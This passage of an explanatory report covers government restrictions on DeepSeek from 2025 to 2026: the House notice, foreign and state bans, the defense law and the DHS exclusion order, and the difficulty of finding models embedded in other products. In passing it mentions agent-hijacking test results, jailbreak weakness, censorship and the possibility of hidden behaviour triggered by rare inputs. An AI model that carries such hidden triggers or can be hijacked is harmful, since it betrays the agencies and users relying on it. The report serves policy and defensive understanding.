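It matters who can legally demand the data. American authorities can obtain records from American companies, but Congress has more to fear from a foreign intelligence service reading its drafts and casework. The House could also negotiate terms with OpenAI and enforce them in an American court, whereas DeepSeek would still have to obey Chinese law even if it signed the same terms. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, told the Associated Press that DeepSeek raised all the same concerns as TikTok, but with information that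 was probably more sensitive.

This argument applies to the app but not to a copy of the model running on American computers. NowSecure urged organizations to delete the app and suggested that they run the model themselves or use a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft. Either option stops data from going to China, which resolves the concerns raised by Wiz, Feroot and the Korean regulator.

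A downloaded copy of the model still behaves as DeepSeek trained it to unless someone modifies it. NowSecure warned that the built-in censorship would remain without customization, and CAISI's hijacking results came from copies running outside DeepSeek's control. Struppek and colleagues wrote that developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A host can partly compensate by adding filters, limiting the model's access to email and files, or switching to a better model. CAISI tested the open-weight models without such extra filters and the American models with theirs, so a carefully run copy might do better than the results suggest.

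For a House office, hosting the model locally would therefore remove the most serious concern and leave some that technical staff can manage. Slanted answers would matter for a briefing on Taiwan but hardly at all for the veteran's letter. Homeland Security went further in its 2026 order, writing that the models themselves "may contain malware", as Bot Mutiny quoted it. The tests described here found no malware, but they were not designed to look for it. Harmful behavior that only a rare input triggers would be difficult to rule out in any model, including an American one.

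## How other governments restricted DeepSeek, from January 2025 to the federal order of 2026

The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek six days before Axios reported the House notice. By mid-February 2025, authorities in Italy, Taiwan, Australia, South Korea and three American states had also acted. Most of them banned DeepSeek from government devices, which did not restrict private use. The privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea acted against the public app to protect all its users. The US government later addressed DeepSeek models inside other companies' products, chiefly in an order that became public in October 2026.

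| Who acted | Date | Legal instrument | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | January 24, 2025 | Email to personnel | Any use, official or private |
| Italy's privacy regulator | January 30, 2025 | Order under EU privacy law | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data |
| NASA | January 31, 2025 | Internal memo | Agency devices, data and networks |
| Texas | January 31, 2025 | Governor's order | State devices |
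| Taiwan | February 3, 2025 | Cabinet decision | Use by government agencies |
| Australia | February 4, 2025 | Binding direction to agencies | DeepSeek products, apps and web services on government systems and devices |
| New York | February 10, 2025 | Governor's order | State devices and networks |
| Virginia | February 11, 2025 | Executive Order 46 | State devices and wireless networks |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | February 15, 2025 | Recommendation that DeepSeek accepted | New downloads from app stores, until late April |
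| Commerce Department bureaus | March 2025 | Messages to staff | Government devices |
| Congress, for the Pentagon | December 18, 2025 | Defense law, section 1532 | Use and purchases, including use by contractors |
| Congress, for intelligence agencies | December 18, 2025 | Defense law, section 6604 | DeepSeek on national security systems |
| Homeland Security | July 24, 2026 (published October 20) | Exclusion and removal order | Civilian agencies' purchases and existing software, including third-party products |

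### The first weeks

The Navy's email was broader than the House notice because it told personnel not to use DeepSeek even privately. A few days later the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, began blocking DeepSeek's website. Some employees had already used DeepSeek on work computers. Others could still use a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, an approved American platform whose founder said it did not connect to Chinese servers.

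NASA and Texas restricted DeepSeek on January 31, 2025. Texas was the first state to ban it, and Governor Greg Abbott's order also covered other Chinese apps such as RedNote. Taiwan barred its government agencies from using DeepSeek. Australia's Home Affairs department ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and block them on government systems, but Australians could still use the app on their own phones.

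On January 28, Italy's regulator asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator found this unsatisfactory and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. Because the order concerned DeepSeek's handling of personal data, it was no reason to stop an Italian company from running a downloaded copy of R1.

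Several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in early February, and the country's privacy regulator then got the company to suspend new downloads while it investigated. People who already had the app could keep using it. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek had stopped sending prompts to a ByteDance affiliate. The download suspension was the only early restriction that DeepSeek had a clear way to end, because the regulator identified specific practices and the company changed them, whereas a company can do much less about a ban based on its nationality.

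### American states and the Commerce Department

New York banned DeepSeek from state devices and networks on February 10, and Virginia followed a day later. Governor Glenn Youngkin's reasons included possible access by the Chinese government, unencrypted data and the model's weakness against jailbreaks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. He gave state workers and contractors until February 12 to delete DeepSeek's apps from state equipment. His order, *EO 46*, also barred everyone from using the apps over the state's wireless networks. That ban covers visitors using private phones on those networks, a situation the House's published restrictions do not address.

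Governors led the response in these three states, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed device bans that would also cover other Chinese AI models (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). Tennessee also barred DeepSeek from its state network.

Federal agencies had no common rule on DeepSeek yet, so they made their own decisions. In March 2025, bureaus of the Commerce Department told staff not to use it on government devices.

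### Bills and a defense law

Two members of the House tried to replace these separate decisions with a law. In early February 2025 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, the Republican who had repeated the China Mobile claim, proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. On March 3 they also wrote to the governors of every state except Texas, New York and Virginia, urging them to ban DeepSeek from state devices.

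The Senate version, S. 765, would give the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies. The bill covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer or a company High-Flyer owns, according to CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. It probably would not apply to an agency that ran R1 through an American cloud provider.

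The No Adversarial AI Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in both chambers on June 25, 2025, is much broader. It would bar executive agencies from buying or using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* mentioned exceptions for research and counterterrorism. A federal council would publish a list of banned models and update it every 180 days, according to EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies*. Agencies could use the list to identify banned models, but it would not show which products contain them.

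The No Adversarial AI Act had still not passed on October 19, 2026. Its sponsor John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, used the words "if passed" that day in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The DeepSeek bill does not appear to have passed on its own either. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

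Part of their content became law on December 18, 2025, when President Trump signed the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the annual defense law. The law contains two separate bans, although TechCrunch, whose account Bot Mutiny relays, described it as a restriction on intelligence systems.

Section 1532 forbids the Pentagon to use or acquire AI from DeepSeek, High-Flyer or companies in the same four countries. Contractors may not use it either. The secretary of defense can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as scientific research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), which also describes the contractor ban. The law firm Freshfields advised that contractors would have to find out who developed an AI system and who owns the developer. This takes more work than deleting an app, especially for contractors that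 buy their software from other companies.

Section 6604 is closer to the DeepSeek bill. It requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek and any successor application from their national security systems, with limited exceptions for security work and research, according to Carahsoft's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY26*. The director of national intelligence had 60 days, until mid-February 2026, to issue standards for the removal. Neither section applied to ordinary computers at civilian agencies such as the Department of Agriculture.

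### Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01

The Department of Homeland Security closed most of that gap under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law grew out of the department's 2017 directive against Kaspersky products, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, later tracked fake DeepSeek sites.

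An order under this law begins with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies. Anyone inside or outside government can refer a supplier or product to it. The council reviews public and nonpublic information, and if it sees a national security risk, it can recommend that agencies stop buying the product, remove it, or both. The supplier can respond to the recommendation. The secretary of homeland security then decides for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for defense agencies, and the director of national intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

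Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the DeepSeek order after such a recommendation. He directed civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from all purchases, including those made through approved product lists and online marketplaces. He also told them to remove DeepSeek products they already had, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as Bot Mutiny quoted the order.

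That last phrase would plainly cover a help-desk program that runs on R1, even if the seller keeps the model on American servers. It is less clear whether it covers a small model that a company trains on R1's answers, or ordinary accounting software whose programmers used a DeepSeek model to write it. Both are "developed using" DeepSeek in some sense, though only the small model would behave much like DeepSeek's.

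Most of the risks Mullin listed concern DeepSeek's own service, such as its servers in China and the data it collects from users. He wrote that prompts from government employees or vendors could "produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs". For copies that run on American servers, the order relies on the possibility that the models themselves contain malware or other security vulnerabilities. CAISI's hijacking tests would have been better support, but the sources Bot Mutiny listed from the footnotes were DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and NowSecure's analysis of the iPhone app.

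In an advisory on September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of malicious distillation, which means training their own models on answers extracted from American ones. The agencies said the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". The federal order was released more than six weeks earlier and does not cite the advisory.

The order exempts national security systems and systems that handle certain highly classified intelligence, because the 2018 law leaves those systems to the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence. The exemption is not a judgment that DeepSeek is safe to use on them.

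The order does not bind the House, because the 2018 law gives Homeland Security power over executive agencies and Congress is a separate branch of government. For the same reason, the House needed its own TikTok ban in 2022. If the Chief Administrative Officer approved DeepSeek, House staff could use it, but employees at the Department of Agriculture still could not.

### The order's date and the 60-day rule

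The order was almost three months old when the public learned of it. Press reports disagree about its date. Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dated Mullin's letter June 26. But the copy of the order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, lists July 24 as its original release date, according to Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also placed it in July. July 24 is the better-supported date. Homeland Security filed the notice on October 19, and the Federal Register published it the next day.

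The delay had a precedent. The first order under the 2018 law, against the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis, took effect on July 11, 2025, but the intelligence director's office did not publish it until September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

Agencies can ask for an exception if they have a "compelling justification", such as needing the product to perform a critical function. They can also propose other ways to reduce the risk. CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency (not CAISI, which tests models), approves or rejects each request in writing.

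The order gives agencies a deadline to apply, "within 60 days of the issuance of this order" as Bot Mutiny quotes it, although Johnson wrote that they must apply 60 days in advance. If July 24 counts as the date of issuance, the deadline passed on September 22, four weeks before publication. If the 60 days began at publication, agencies have until December 19. The notice does not specify which date to count from, but July 24 fits the wording better if agencies received the order in July.

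The delay could have been harder on contractors. A standard clause forbids them to supply or use a banned product in their government work and requires them to check a federal contracting website for new orders, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. Contractors had no way of seeing the order in August, so they could not have complied with it then. The National Law Review also pointed out, after the Acronis order, that nobody has defined the "use" that the clause prohibits. It is unclear, for example, whether a contractor would break the rule if an employee scheduled meetings about a federal project with a DeepSeek-based program.

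### China's objection and the chances of a lawsuit

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said Beijing opposes "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade ..." and promised that it would protect Chinese companies' interests.

Her objection to the order is weak for the app itself but stronger for third-party products that never send data to China. A narrower order could have exempted copies of the model that an agency or an American host controls and has tested. But agencies would then have had to verify each seller's claims about where its model runs, and a blanket rule is easier to write into a contract.

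DeepSeek could challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of being notified. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the same court read the 2018 law broadly when it backed the Pentagon's removal of the American AI company Anthropic from its supply chain, a precedent that would make DeepSeek's challenge difficult. The two most detailed press accounts of the order, by Johnson and Bot Mutiny, mention no lawsuit or approved exceptions and do not report how much DeepSeek software agencies have found.

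### Finding a model inside other software

Agencies may not know how much DeepSeek software they have. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) called third-party products a major tracking challenge. Mullin encouraged agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks until they had removed DeepSeek completely. Monitoring should detect an employee opening the DeepSeek app, but it would not identify a copy of R1 on an agency's own computer. If a product sends text to an American cloud provider, its traffic looks much the same whichever model the provider uses.

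Two House committees investigated the same problem in private companies. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, announced the investigation on April 29, 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). They began with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, and later added the delivery company DoorDash.

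The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote in its November 20 joint report with Moolenaar's committee that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without disclosure of its origin. The committees contrasted this with Huawei's telecom equipment, which workers could find and unplug, though Congress paid billions to replace it.

Ordinary purchasing records are little help in showing whether a company uses Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no contract with one. Yet DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, and Airbnb used modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, run on American servers, to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The committees accepted that running the models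 in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

A federal agency that wants to comply therefore has to ask its suppliers, who may have to ask theirs. Removal can also be slow. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. But Mullin told agencies to remove DeepSeek "immediately" or seek an exception.

The order does not restrict private companies' own use of DeepSeek. As of June 2026, the government had held off putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). Companies can keep releasing products built on DeepSeek models, so an agency that has cleared its software will have to check again when it buys a new product or when a supplier changes models.
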